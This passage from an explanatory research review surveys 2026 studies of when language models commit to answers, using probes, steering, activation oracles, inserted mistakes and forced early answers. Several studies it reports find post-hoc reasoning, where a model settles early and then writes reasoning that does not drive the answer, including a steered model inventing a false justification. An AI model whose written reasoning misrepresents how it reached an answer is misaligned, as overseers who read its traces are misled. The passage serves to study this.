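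A probe that predicts a model's final answer may be picking up something else that usually goes with it, such as the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this possibility in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate. The model had not yet named the right candidate, which it went on to choose.

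Han and colleagues trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer. The first was right 96.6 per cent of the time and the second 22.1 per cent, compared with 18.6 per cent for guessing. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers replaced the activations before one mention with those from before another, the next candidate changed as intended in 70 per cent of cases, but the final answer hardly ever changed.

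The result doesn't generalise to all probes. With Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, the final answer was much more predictable than the next mention. The probe for the final answer beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next mention beat its own baseline by 23. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so Han and colleagues can't say which of them caused the different result. Researchers therefore have a reason to check what a probe is predicting before they call it a decision.

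Even a real tendency towards an answer may be reversible. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Jo then used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in five of six runs that ended in "drive".

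Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it late. But six runs are very few, and the model went on to write "drive" from the same state that the oracle read as "walk", so the oracle's reading was not the model's final choice. The oracle may have been picking up the subject of the discussion instead of a preference.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the answer that can be read from a model's activations from the answer the model would give if made to respond at that point, since the two can differ. In its arithmetic experiments, probes could read information about carried digits throughout the reasoning, but the answer the model would give usually became consistently correct only near the end.

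If steering a model flips its choice, that is evidence that the direction of steering influences the outcome, but it doesn't show that the model had already committed to a choice. An undecided model might well be easier to steer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), steering often flipped the answers of five models without special training in reasoning. In one case, a model justified its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so part of the effect may have been on the choice of the last word. Cox and colleagues had little success in steering a reasoning model.

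Failure to steer a model doesn't prove that it had committed to an action. Okcu and colleagues could predict from an agent's activations how settled it was, but steering those activations produced the intended move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as random steering. The agent may have been committed, or the steering may have targeted the wrong place. The dispute over the readiness potential is similar, because a signal that comes before a choice isn't necessarily the choice itself.

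### Changing the thoughts that follow

A language model has committed to a choice when further thought would no longer change it. Researchers can test this directly by restarting the model from any token with different text to see whether the choice changes. Luo and colleagues couldn't do this with rats because they couldn't rerun a trial with different clicks.

Okcu and colleagues stopped their agent and added a sentence asserting that its second-ranked move was correct. This sentence always changed the agent's top-ranked move when the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and still did so in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the top-ranked move in 9.6 per cent of cases overall.

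When Scalena and colleagues changed a fifth of the numbers up to the boundary in reasoning traces for mathematics competition problems, the answer changed in 39 per cent of runs, compared with 5 per cent when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. The comparison slightly favours their view, because in the first case they removed everything after the boundary, while in the second the model could still read the intact early reasoning. They call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer, but changing half the numbers in it altered the answer in 28 per cent of runs, so the term fits only when that reasoning is left unaltered.

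Cox and colleagues found the clearest evidence that a model's answer can be predictable before the model is committed to it. In one task, models had to spot anachronisms in statements about history. Before the models did any reasoning, probes predicted their answers almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.988. But when the researchers gave the models reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

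If a model would never have written the inserted mistake itself, a choice that changes in response to it may still have been safe from the model's own later thoughts. It is reasonable to call such a choice "committed", but in a weaker sense than the one applied to the woman considering leaving her job. The raise that might have kept her there would also have come from outside, and it still counted against her being committed. Most of the evidence about language models concerns the weaker sense, that is, whether a preference lasts when the reasoning takes its normal course.

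### Easy questions and hard ones

In that weaker sense, models often settle early. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3 models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in 32 per cent of queries, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. When the task was to pick a tool from a list, the models almost never switched. This supports Esakkiraja and colleagues' finding that models choose tools early, and it is better evidence than a probe because it uses the models' own answers. The paper's title is too strong if it is taken to mean that reasoning seldom matters, since the answer changed in about a third of the queries.

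*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared easy and hard questions on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The study used a probe, forced answers, and a second language model, which was used to detect whether the written trace had reached an answer. On exam questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the second model could find an answer in the text. For DeepSeek-R1 on graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, which is expected if the model is working out the answer as it writes. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for GPT-OSS. The text backtracked almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, so "wait" in a trace often reflects a change inside the model.

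The results of Cox and colleagues fit this pattern. Their probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, raising one model's accuracy from 65 to 90 per cent. The model can hardly have settled on its answer beforehand in the cases that account for this gain. Scalena and colleagues found that models often gave confident answers before the boundary and later revised them, and that traces with such revisions were more than twice as long. But they found that the position of the boundary depends more on the model than on the task, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

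All these models write from left to right, so the answer comes last on the page even if the model committed to it before writing the reasoning. Masked diffusion language models can fill in the positions of a text in any order. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that they sometimes fix the final answer before most of the reasoning displayed above it. When the researchers reserved a one-token slot for the answer, all three models they tested filled it very early, and delaying the answer improved their accuracy. The generation record of these models shows the step at which the answer becomes permanent, but a reader who saw only the finished text would assume the answer came last.
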